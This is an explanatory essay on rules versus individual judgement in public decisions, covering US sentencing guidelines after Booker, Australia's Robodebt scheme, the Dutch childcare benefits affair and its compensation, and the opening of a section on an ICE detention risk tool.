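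If every judge gave every defendant 35 months, the gap between judges would be zero, but the system would be absurd. The gap measures only how differently judges treat similar cases, and a bigger worry is that it misses different cases that the guidelines treat alike. Adelman, himself a federal trial judge, and Deitrich think this problem is unavoidable, because sentencing is partly a moral judgement and no chart can list everything that might bear on it. The average sentence also rose by six months while the gap between judges shrank by one month. Congress was responsible for much of that rise, and a commission could in principle narrow the gap without lengthening sentences. But Frankel had said he would accept this trade, and it meant longer sentences for most defendants.

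### After *Booker*

In 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges back much of their discretion, because of the right to trial by jury rather than concern for defendants' personal circumstances. It held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory guidelines violated that right, since judges were raising the range based on facts that they alone had found, using a "more likely than not" standard. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they could then choose a sentence outside it, called a "variance", based on the broad factors that Congress had listed in the 1984 Act.

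If Frankel was right, sentences should have become less consistent again, and in some places they did. In one federal court, the gap between the sentences of the more lenient and more severe judges grew to an average of over two years in cases without a mandatory minimum. Some of its judges sentenced below the guideline range about as often as before, while others did so three or four times as often.

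Race was the more serious concern. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, used data on all federal defendants and found that after *Booker*, black defendants' sentences grew by two months relative to those of comparable white defendants, or 4% of the average sentence. An earlier version, Yang (2012), described this as almost doubling the racial gap. Yang also matched defendants to their randomly assigned judges and found larger disparities among judges appointed after *Booker* than among those who had worked under mandatory guidelines. She suggests that the longer-serving judges had made a habit of following the guidelines. If so, rules can continue to restrain people after they stop being compulsory, but the restraint weakens as those people retire.

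Other researchers disagree. Starr and Rehavi, in *Mandatory sentencing and racial disparity* (2013), followed cases from arrest to sentence and looked for a jump at the time of the ruling, to help separate its effects from existing trends. They found no evidence that racial disparity had increased, although an unexplained gap persisted throughout. Fischman and Schanzenbach, in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, concluded that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparity, and they saw mandatory minimums as a more important cause of it.

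Part of this dispute is about method. The Sentencing Commission, which reported a marked increase in disparity, compared black and white defendants who had the same recommended range and the same exposure to a mandatory minimum. Fischman and Schanzenbach object that *Booker* itself may have changed both. If prosecutors start charging black defendants more harshly, a comparison of people with the same charges will miss it. Yang's two-month estimate is serious evidence, but it doesn't settle whether judges' discretion makes racial disparity worse.

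### Discretion moves to the prosecutor

Critics say that discretion in the American federal courts passed to prosecutors, much as it passed to software designers when Dutch agencies automated their decisions. Under a binding sentencing table, the sentence follows from the facts and the charge, and prosecutors choose the charge. They also decide what plea bargain to offer, and about 97% of federal convictions now come from guilty pleas, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025).

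The police gained influence too. In the cocaine case, the undercover agent decided how much to buy. If he had asked for 450 grams, the sentencing range would have been 37 to 46 months instead of 24 to 30. At 500 grams, the seller would have faced a mandatory minimum of five years, with narrow exceptions. Before the guidelines, a judge who thought the agent had inflated the deal could have ignored the extra quantity.

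Prosecutors did not use their power uniformly. In 1994, defendants in eastern Pennsylvania received sentence reductions for helping the prosecution in 49.3% of cases, compared with 8.5% in Connecticut, where a committee had to approve each request. A defendant's sentence might therefore depend on the prosecutor's office instead of the judge, and researchers who measured the gap between judges did not measure this. Anderson and colleagues thought the guidelines might have made such differences matter more, because judges could no longer correct for them. Adelman and Deitrich argue that the judge is a defendant's only realistic protection against an unreasonable prosecutor. A prosecutor is also one side in the dispute, and usually makes these choices in private.

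Defenders of the guidelines reply that prosecutors chose charges before 1987 as well, and that a judge with wide discretion could make an unfair charge worse as easily as correct it. The Commission also foresaw the problem. Under its guidelines, the sentencing range reflects what the defendant actually did, including some uncharged conduct, so dropping a charge doesn't necessarily lower the range. A probation officer investigates the facts independently and reports them to the judge. Plea agreements could weaken this safeguard, though. In a survey from the mid-1990s, chief probation officers in two-thirds of the districts that responded said that guilty pleas often came with an agreement between prosecution and defence about the guideline facts or calculations.

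A better answer is that much of the prosecutors' power comes from mandatory minimums, which Congress enacted separately and could repeal without changing the sentencing table. Yang's study supports this, finding that prosecutors responded to *Booker* by charging black defendants with mandatory minimums that prevented judges from giving shorter sentences. Prosecutors could therefore still limit judges' choices after judges regained their discretion. The objection shows that equal treatment requires more than rules for judges, and it supports restraining prosecutors as much as it supports giving judges more discretion.

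### What the 2025 amendments changed

For two decades after *Booker*, judges calculated the range, then considered the departures described in the guidelines manual, and then considered the wider factors in the statute. The second step gradually became unnecessary because the third also let judges sentence outside the range, through what are called variances. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) describes a steady decline in departures as judges turned to variances. Effective 1 November 2025, the Commission removed the second step, along with nearly all departures and the old guidance on personal circumstances. Reductions for helping the prosecution remain in another form.

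Judges now have wide authority to take personal circumstances into account. The statute requires them to consider the defendant's history and characteristics and to impose a sentence that is sufficient but no greater than necessary. The judge in the cocaine case must still start from 24 to 30 months, but may sentence the man to a year, or to probation, because of his mother. In most districts the form on which the judge explains such a choice is sealed, so the next defendant's lawyer can't look it up. Mandatory minimums still apply, so if the agent had bought 500 grams, the man's mother would probably have made little difference to his sentence.

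The amendment changed the manual more than it changed what judges could do. *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Ifrah Law, is subtitled "Fewer Steps, Same Dance". The Commission has kept cutting the manual, voting in April 2026 to delete 26 of the 298 offence details that can raise or lower a level, on the grounds that courts rarely used them.

A judge who is free to consider more about a person may still consider the wrong things. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on computer tools that predict reoffending, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) divide the information that judges have and the tools lack into relevant information, such as signs of remorse, and noise, such as the effects of a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. A judge with discretion can respond to both. The tools might in theory make such judgements more consistent, but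 they have had at most modest effects on sentences so far, partly because judges often override them.

Meixner (2026) argues in *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* that the amendment has brought back the problem Frankel identified. The guidelines measured the crime in great detail but almost entirely neglected how circumstances such as a traumatic childhood or an untreated mental illness should affect the sentence. For years the Commission told judges that such circumstances should not count in most cases, and now it offers no guidance on them. Two judges who both sympathise with the man and his mother could still differ by a year or more over how much her care should reduce his sentence. Frankel wanted guidelines that gave such circumstances a known weight, but the Commission has never set one for any part of a defendant's background except the criminal record.

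## Australia's Robodebt: treating the human check as a cost to be saved

The American sentencing guidelines limited how judges could weigh the facts of a case, but the court still had to find out what the facts were. In July 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink offices, began to recover suspected overpayments without establishing the facts in most cases. Under the scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people using a calculation that its own analysis had shown to be usually wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

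### What staff did before 2015

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when the person needs it. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. Employers separately reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as a single annual figure, and the Department of Human Services (DHS) had compared the two sets of figures for years. Each year, a compliance officer reviewed the roughly 20,000 files where the difference was largest and an overpayment seemed most likely. The officer asked the recipient about the difference and, if that didn't explain it, required the employer to give more detail about the pay. DHS could raise a debt only after this review. Staff occasionally averaged a person's income over several fortnights, usually because the recipient agreed that the pay had been regular.

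Little of this work involved discretion, because the Social Security Act fixed the benefit once the officer knew what somebody had earned in a fortnight. The officer needed skill to find out the earnings and to notice when an odd figure had an innocent explanation.

Under Robodebt, DHS treated the employer's figure as sufficient evidence of a debt and asked the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient didn't reply, or couldn't document another figure, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given and calculated the debt, often with a 10% penalty. The burden of proof shifted from DHS to the recipient. The letters asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were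 embarrassed to tell a former employer that they had claimed benefits.

### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then lost her job. From January to June she earned nothing and received a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real income test, a recipient could earn $100 a fortnight with no reduction in benefit, and lost 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Her employer reported $26,000 for the year.

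| January to June | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |
| Debt with 10% penalty | $0 | $6,435 |

She had reported her income correctly every fortnight. Averaging moved $13,000 of her wages from the months when she was working to the months when she wasn't. If her employer had given the dates of the job, the software would have put the wages in the right fortnights and found no debt, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year. Even if she had logged on and correctly confirmed that she earned $26,000 that year, DHS would have averaged the figure. It did not warn people that this would happen.

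An expert report to the Royal Commission, summarised by its author on the website Austaxpolicy, found that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. In 2014, before the scheme started, DHS had compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The percentage doesn't show how big the differences were, but it should have ruled out using averaging as proof of a debt.

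### Savings booked in advance

The government presented the scheme in its May 2015 budget as the main part of a package that would save $1.7 billion over five years. The Cabinet proposal was for 866,857 reviews covering three tax years, about 14 times as many as staff would have done at the old rate. Its estimate of gross savings was $1.1 billion, or roughly $1,270 per review. Officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies were debts, though a discrepancy was not necessarily an overpayment. The Royal Commission also pointed out that staff had already been checking the 20,000 or so files a year that probably accounted for most of the money owed.

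Checking the rest by hand would have taken a lot of work. In 2023 Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, reviewed a sample of other old debts. Investigating a debt took an average of 1 hour 9 minutes and recalculating it took 3 hours 41 minutes, according to an internal email published on Right to Know, a freedom-of-information website. At that rate, 866,857 full reviews would occupy about 2,500 people for a year. This is a rough estimate because many reviews would not have needed a recalculation. People also made many mistakes. Services Australia checked the quality of 506 recalculations and found only 62% correct, according to another document on Right to Know. DHS had good reason to want help from computers, but that did not justify its decision to stop asking what people had earned.

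The savings depended on keeping recipients away from staff. DHS deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters, as the Dutch traffic-fines agency had once done with its penalty notices, and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond, far more than officials had assumed when they prepared the budget. Some former recipients had moved house or no longer checked the online account to which DHS sent its notices. Because DHS used averaging when people did not respond, the pilot suggested that most of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong. A manager stopped a draft briefing on the results from going to the head of the department.

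In September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the number of people its staff had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The Royal Commission found that senior staff measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. An unanswered letter counted towards both, and so did a false debt unless the recipient disproved it. Similarly, a wrongful refusal cost an American state nothing in the AFDC audit.

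The savings never reached the forecast. DHS had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries.

### Legal advice that nobody wanted

A separate department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for welfare law. In late 2014 its lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. DHS officials responded by removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from the draft brief for the minister, Scott Morrison. The version he signed in February 2015 still mentioned DSS's view that the scheme needed new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March omitted that view and stated that no legislation was necessary and that DHS would not change how it assessed income.

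The government could have asked Parliament to permit averaging, but that would have changed the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought such a change would certainly have met opposition.

After newspapers reported a wave of false debts around Christmas 2016, DSS obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or case. DSS gave it to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, but held back the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for the earlier advice, DSS handed it over and falsely said that DHS had since changed its plans. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers relied on that report for the next two years.

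Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected those debts without appealing, and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS paid for the advice but never had it finalised. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero using other evidence, hoping to end the case, rather than defend averaging in court. DHS was therefore able to look at individual circumstances, and did so for people who challenged their debts, which helped to keep a judge from ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

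The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged figures could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government stopped relying on averaged figures alone in November, and settled a second lawsuit, brought by Deanna Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect.

### Employees who objected

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, who failed to engage with her concerns, according to the Royal Commission. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor retired that year after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded.

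Another long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist the same month that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. Within 15 minutes of hearing about the story, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, dictated a response that did not address incorrect debts. The public statement dismissed the allegations as "incorrect", although DHS recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check.

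Kristin Lumley, an official at DSS, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, but her managers refused her request for outside legal advice. When a more senior official approved getting advice in 2018, Lumley gave the instructions that led to the Clayton Utz draft, and she later raised the draft repeatedly with her superiors. These employees mostly got no response. SBS reported that a 2024 review of officials' conduct found that intimidating leadership had discouraged critical discussion at DHS, and that people often saw criticism as an obstacle to government policy. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports an unresolved allegation of worse treatment, from an employee who says the agency mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission.

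### Refunds, settlements and findings on officials

A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice* (2022), estimated that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 of them and cancelled the debts. In November 2020, on the day a class action was due to go to trial, it agreed to pay another $112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence of what officials knew. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation, and that planned laws would exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

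Money could not repair all of the harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme, and Holmes was confident there had been other such deaths.

Sixteen current and former officials faced inquiries into whether they had broken the public service's code of conduct. In 2024, the public service commissioner announced that Campbell had breached it 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times. According to The New Daily (2024), Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice and resuming averaging in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate.

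The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neither was referred for prosecution, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient. The investigation found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption commission blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that their advice was misleading. The Royal Commission, by contrast, had concluded that he allowed Cabinet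 to be misled because he failed to make an obvious inquiry.

### Was the algorithm at fault?

Robodebt relied on averaging, which is simple division, and DHS had already used it widely without the online system. From July 2015 employees ran a manual version of the scheme, which used the same figures from employers and greatly increased the use of averaging. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes debt notices that went out "with no human oversight", which was true of the online system in 2016. In 2017 DHS restored a manual step before each averaged debt, but over the following three financial years it still used averaging in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations. Bringing an employee back made little difference while DHS still accepted a missing reply as grounds for a debt.

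Australian law contained a precise rule, based on actual fortnightly earnings, that protected recipients. DHS broke the rule because finding out those earnings cost money. Robodebt therefore also doesn't fit the usual complaint that computers apply rules too strictly. The Dutch childcare benefits affair comes closer to that.

Automation still made the scheme much more harmful. DHS could hardly have sent 20,000 letters a week without it, and the software also made mistakes, such as counting one job twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The software also generated most of the orders that took money from people's tax refunds or bank accounts. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost $11,500 from her account without warning in 2017.

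The Royal Commission wrote that "empathy could not be programmed into the Scheme". But DHS often didn't use what it already knew. One man who died by suicide had told the department in 2015 about his depression and suicidal thoughts, but his file lacked the marker that identified vulnerable people. Current software could find such a statement in a file within seconds.

Software able to read payslips, employers' letters and old declarations would also have made checking earnings far cheaper, though somebody would still have had to ask employers for records that DHS didn't hold. But an accurate check would have removed many of the debts, including that of the woman in the example, who owed nothing. According to the Royal Commission, the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging, so a cheaper check would have met DHS's concern about staff costs but not its need for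 revenue. A careful search of all the files might have found some real overpayments that staff had never had time to look for, but nobody knows how much they would have been worth.

*No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that a private member's bill in September 2026 proposed mandatory transparency, human oversight and rights of review for automated government decisions. Human oversight would have helped Robodebt's recipients only if staff could examine the evidence and cancel the debt, which the anonymous Centrelink worker said they were prevented from doing. The Royal Commission made similar proposals, and also recommended that departments document the data and assumptions behind savings forecasts and give them to the finance department, which could then test whether the expected debts were likely to exist.

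## Dutch childcare benefits: strict rules, then the price of restoring individual judgement

Australia's welfare department broke a rule that protected recipients, whereas the Dutch tax authority, which also pays benefits, enforced a harsh rule it had largely invented. Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. If they had underpaid the childcare provider or left out a signature, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Since then it has tried to establish individually what each family lost, at an expected cost of €11.6 billion.

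### A whole year's allowance for one missing payment

The allowance covers part of the childcare bill, and parents pay the rest as a "personal contribution". Families with lower incomes receive a larger allowance. Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €12,000 a year and leave €500 of their contribution unpaid.

| | Poorer family | Richer family |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance received | €10,800 | €4,000 |
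| Personal contribution due | €1,200 | €8,000 |
| Contribution left unpaid | €500 | €500 |
| Repayment under "all or nothing" | €10,800 | €4,000 |
| Repayment in proportion to the unpaid part of the bill | €450 | €167 |

Both made the same mistake, but the poorer family owes far more, and it has already spent the money on childcare.

The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found no sign in the law or the debates on it that legislators wanted an all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the authority's benefits office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut the allowance to zero when a parent had not paid the contribution. He replied that the office could set a lower allowance and should assess each case on its merits, though he thought the strict reading of the law "arguable". The office chose the strict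 reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters.

The office then asked the courts to confirm its strict reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, let that reading stand, and did so again when the office extended it from unpaid contributions to administrative errors. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for benefits, wanted the parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. After a new ruling that December, his officials told him that the law, as the office had asked the courts to read it, left no alternative to full recovery, and he accepted this.

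The Council of State also advises on bills, and in 2004 its advisory department had recommended a hardship clause for the new benefits law. The cabinet refused. According to the inquiry's summary, it argued that the benefits office made so many payments that it had to operate like a machine, and that exceptions would disrupt it. Members of parliament considered adding a clause but dropped the idea. Officials who thought parents were cheats might not have been willing to use a hardship clause, but having one would have made it much harder for the office to say that the law left it no choice.

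### Why leniency became dangerous

In spring 2013, Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Weekers and two senior officials addressed the benefits staff in person and told them enough was enough. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a new ministerial committee on fraud and later acknowledged that its emphasis on toughness may have made staff feel they could cross boundaries.

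The office also had a financial target. It received €25 million for extra checks but had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits, and its directors ran it on this basis until 2019. An official who accepted a parent's explanation made this target harder to meet. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second inquiry, by the House of Representatives, concluded that such arrangements encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none. It also found that MPs and journalists had pushed for the tougher policy, and that the laws no longer distinguished fraud from mistakes.

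Clumsy enforcement could also end a career if it affected enough people at once. Weekers resigned in early 2014 after a new rule about bank accounts delayed payments to many claimants. The parents who faced huge repayments were less visible, and ministers mostly heard about them as individual cases. Later in 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the missing contribution, but the ministry in charge of childcare policy didn't want to change the law, and neither minister pursued the proposal. In 2017 an internal adviser recommended compensation for one group of parents, but the office's managers rejected the advice.

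The office was especially harsh to parents it suspected of malice or gross negligence. Other debtors could usually pay what they could afford for two years, but these parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments or risk losing their car or home. The poorer family in the example would have to pay €450 every month, whereas under a proportionate rule it would have paid €450 only once. Between 2012 and 2019 the office put 25,000 to 35,000 people in this category. According to a later random check, 94% of these decisions were unjustified by present-day criteria, because the office had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded its reason, or had not told the parents what it was.

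A 2016 memo proposed going further and applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. This would have replaced a judgement about a person's honesty with a check on the size of their debt, which the all-or-nothing approach had already inflated. The inquiry could not find out what happened to the proposal.

### Whom the office checked

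A strict rule does not guarantee equal treatment if the organisation mainly enforces it against people it already distrusts. The childcare benefit rule was the same for everyone, but the tax office chose whom to investigate. From 2013 it checked more applications before paying, using a risk model to select them. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators, and passed suspicious cases to staff, who could ask for more documents. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the model discriminatory because it had used applicants' nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the tax office had also admitted singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they were dual nationals.

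Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. A special team investigated providers, and the benefits office then stopped the allowances of whole groups of their customers before examining any of them individually. Officials spoke of an "80/20" split between guilty and innocent parents, but the inquiry found no figures to support it. In one case, involving 287 parents, investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider.

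The model selected people for checks, whereas the software in Robodebt also calculated the debts. Dutch staff carried out these checks by hand, although the law-review site Jotwell, discussing Sofia Ranchordás's work on administrative empathy, presents the affair as an example of algorithms deciding without a human. Staff could see what a parent had paid and what was missing, but they could do little with this information because the office treated small and large errors alike.

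The Council of State abandoned its earlier position in October 2019 and apologised to parents in 2021, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 25 December 2019, a decree made the allowance proportionate to the childcare costs parents had actually paid. This was the most important legal change, but it gave officials no new discretion, because it replaced a bad rule with a better one that a computer can apply just as easily.

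### The flat payment of €30,000

When compensating families, the government at first distinguished between parents who had suffered from biased investigations and parents who had made minor mistakes and suffered from overly strict rules. The second group had its own scheme, but in December 2020 the government moved them to the more generous compensation scheme, as Herstel Toeslagen's *Hardship scheme* explains. The government also promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever the family had lost.

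A new recovery office in the finance ministry gave each parent a quick first check, followed by a full assessment of the file. By the end of 2025 it had assessed nearly all of the roughly 69,000 registered parents and recognised 43,753 as victims, according to written answers to MPs in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives. After the full assessment, about 60% of victims received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400.

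For most victims, the detailed work on their file did not change the amount, but it mattered a great deal to 14,805 parents whom the first check had rejected and the full assessment recognised. A flat payment saves the office from calculating a loss, but the office still has to decide who qualifies, and a quick check was not good enough for that.

The recovery office grew from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025, then shrank to 1,562 a year later as the assessments ended. It was slow even with the extra staff. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five. There were also 8,703 objections waiting. The committee that advises on objections took 21 weeks on average, although the law allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, or 18 with an extension.

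### Ten years of work in the queue

For families who had lost a job or a home because of the demands, €30,000 might cover only part of the damage. They could ask a separate body, the Commission for Actual Damage, to work out their real loss. By early 2026 about 9,000 parents were in its queue, and it could handle about 900 a year. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the repair, wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that this process was never meant for so many people.

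On the advice of a committee, the government therefore went back to standard amounts. Parents can now choose between two routes that use the same scale. They can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out an amount from it, or they can enter their losses on a government website called MijnHerstel ("my recovery"). Both routes are largely based on the presumption that the tax authority's demands caused what went wrong in the family. Parents who find the standard offer unsuitable can still ask for an individual calculation, but they have to show it is plausible that the demands caused the damage. Palmen expected many of them to get less this way, and they can't return to the standard offer afterwards.

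Individual treatment here will often be less generous than the rule, unlike under an ordinary hardship clause, and the parent takes the risk. The standard routes also don't fit everyone. Some parents did owe the money but wrongly lost their right to a payment plan, so the presumption about causes makes little sense for them. Others had to repay so little that it is doubtful the demand did lasting harm, and the government was still working out a policy for them.

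The standard routes also have a queue. The government has dropped the target of 14,000 SGH settlements a year as unrealistic. In September 2026, SGH was finishing about 300 cases a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The MP Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, put the wait before SGH takes up a claim at 180 days. The website can produce an offer within a month, yet four out of five parents choose SGH. They may want a person to hear them out, or they may not trust a government website after what happened, but the figures don't show which.

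SGH's method has also cost more than planned. SGH attributes this partly to the ministry, which wants many documents proving the damage. Parents who lost their allowance over missing paperwork are unlikely to have welcomed this, but a recent newspaper investigation suggests why the ministry might want the documents.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, as summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Those parents would make up almost half of all recognised victims, and the payments would total at least €600 million. The number comes from seven people who had worked closely on the assessments, so it is less certain than the official counts. According to NRC, senior officials and politicians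 ignored internal warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back. Officials had reason to fear making wrongful payments in 2013, but after 2021 they probably had more reason to fear rejecting real victims.

### "Maatwerk" and its limits

The 2024 inquiry wanted the government to guarantee individual treatment, which the Dutch call *maatwerk*, meaning something made to measure. Its recommendations included a right to personal contact and a system of penalties that always takes individual circumstances into account. The inquiry also warned that the patterns behind the affair were still in place and that it "could happen again tomorrow".

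Palmen wrote in 2026 that *maatwerk* is "our standard" for people whom the general measures don't suit. It is hard to tell how often they get it. When MPs asked how many parents had invoked the hardship clause over informal debts, such as loans from relatives, the government answered that parents had filed 321 objections about such debts, often invoking the clause, but it didn't say how many had succeeded. In a survey of parents who had gone through the objection procedure, 47% thought the final decision did justice to their situation and 29% thought it didn't.

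Local councils have the most freedom. They help families with housing, income, work, family life and health under a personal plan, without requiring proof that the tax authority caused a family's debts. The government has no national figures on this help, but it knows that the kind and amount vary between councils. Three councils with many victims had waiting lists in early 2026. The government has appointed a coordinator to reduce the differences, and in October 2026 it sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps, deadlines and support more clearly (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). Lipsky saw American reformers alternate between compassion and impartiality in the same way.

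1848.nl's *Stand van de uitvoering sociale zekerheid* (2026), a copy of the government's half-yearly report on social security, emphasises simpler rules that people can understand and agencies can carry out, so the rest of the welfare system has not simply moved towards more discretion either. That is a reasonable lesson from the affair, since the childcare allowance had so many conditions that parents were bound to make mistakes. But simple rules fit fewer cases, so agencies will still need to make exceptions.

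### What made the repair expensive

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. In March 2026 the government still expected a total of no more than €11.6 billion, but by October the budget was heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Dividing €11.6 billion by the number of recognised victims gives about €265,000 each, though the total also pays for children, former partners, debts and local support.

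The bill could still grow. The government has paid 115,368 children of victims an average of about €7,000. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for the harm suffered by one victim's children. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) described the ruling and asked the state secretary to respond. If other children can rely on the ruling, the government may have to assess many more individual losses. It aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027.

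Most of this money compensates for the harm, and a smaller part pays for judging cases. Of the €4.3 billion in the budget for 2026 onwards, the government expected to spend about 55% on additional damages, 20% on other payments and support, and 25%, or roughly €1.1 billion, on running the schemes. That last share is large, but it pays for a much harder task than the one the benefits office had avoided. To treat the poorer family fairly in 2012, an official needed to know only the childcare bill and how much of it the family had paid. Ten years later, an assessor had to reconstruct the office's decisions from a file that might exceed a thousand pages. In 2025, it took an average of 91 days just to anonymise a file and provide it. Somebody then had to judge whether a demand for €10,800 had caused a parent to lose a job or a marriage to end.

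The repair bill is therefore better evidence of the cost of rebuilding individual judgement than of the cost of exercising it at the time. Listening to every parent before reclaiming anything would have required more staff, and the cabinet was cutting the tax authority's budget. But the savings from strictness look small beside the repair bill. If the office had met the target of recouping €25 million a year in wrongly awarded benefits, it would have needed more than 460 years to cover that bill.

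Software able to weigh circumstances would have made little difference to the original decision, because the State Advocate had already suggested a fair alternative that needed only arithmetic. It could help more with compensating the parents. The recovery office says it uses algorithms only to support staff, for example by suggesting the next step in a case. A system that could read a thousand-page file and reconstruct the events in it would shorten the queue for individual assessment, and the government could then rely less on standard amounts that also go to people who lost little. The government would still have to decide how much proof to demand from parents it had wrongly accused of fraud.

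## US immigration detention: a risk tool that lost the option to recommend release

The Dutch cabinet refused to give its benefits office a hardship clause because exceptions would disrupt the office's work. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people the government wants to deport, already had the legal power to make exceptions. From 2012 it also had software that assessed how much reason there was to detain each person. In June 2017 ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release. The software still labelled some people low-risk, but ICE detained nearly everyone it arrested in New York.

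### How the tool scored a person

Immigration detention is civil, so the government may use it to make sure people attend their hearings and to protect the public, but not to punish them. Congress requires ICE to detain some groups, such as people with certain convictions. For everyone else, an ICE officer first decides whether to release the person, set a bond (a deposit of at least $1,500) or detain them without bond. A detainee can then ask an immigration judge for release, but may wait weeks for a hearing.

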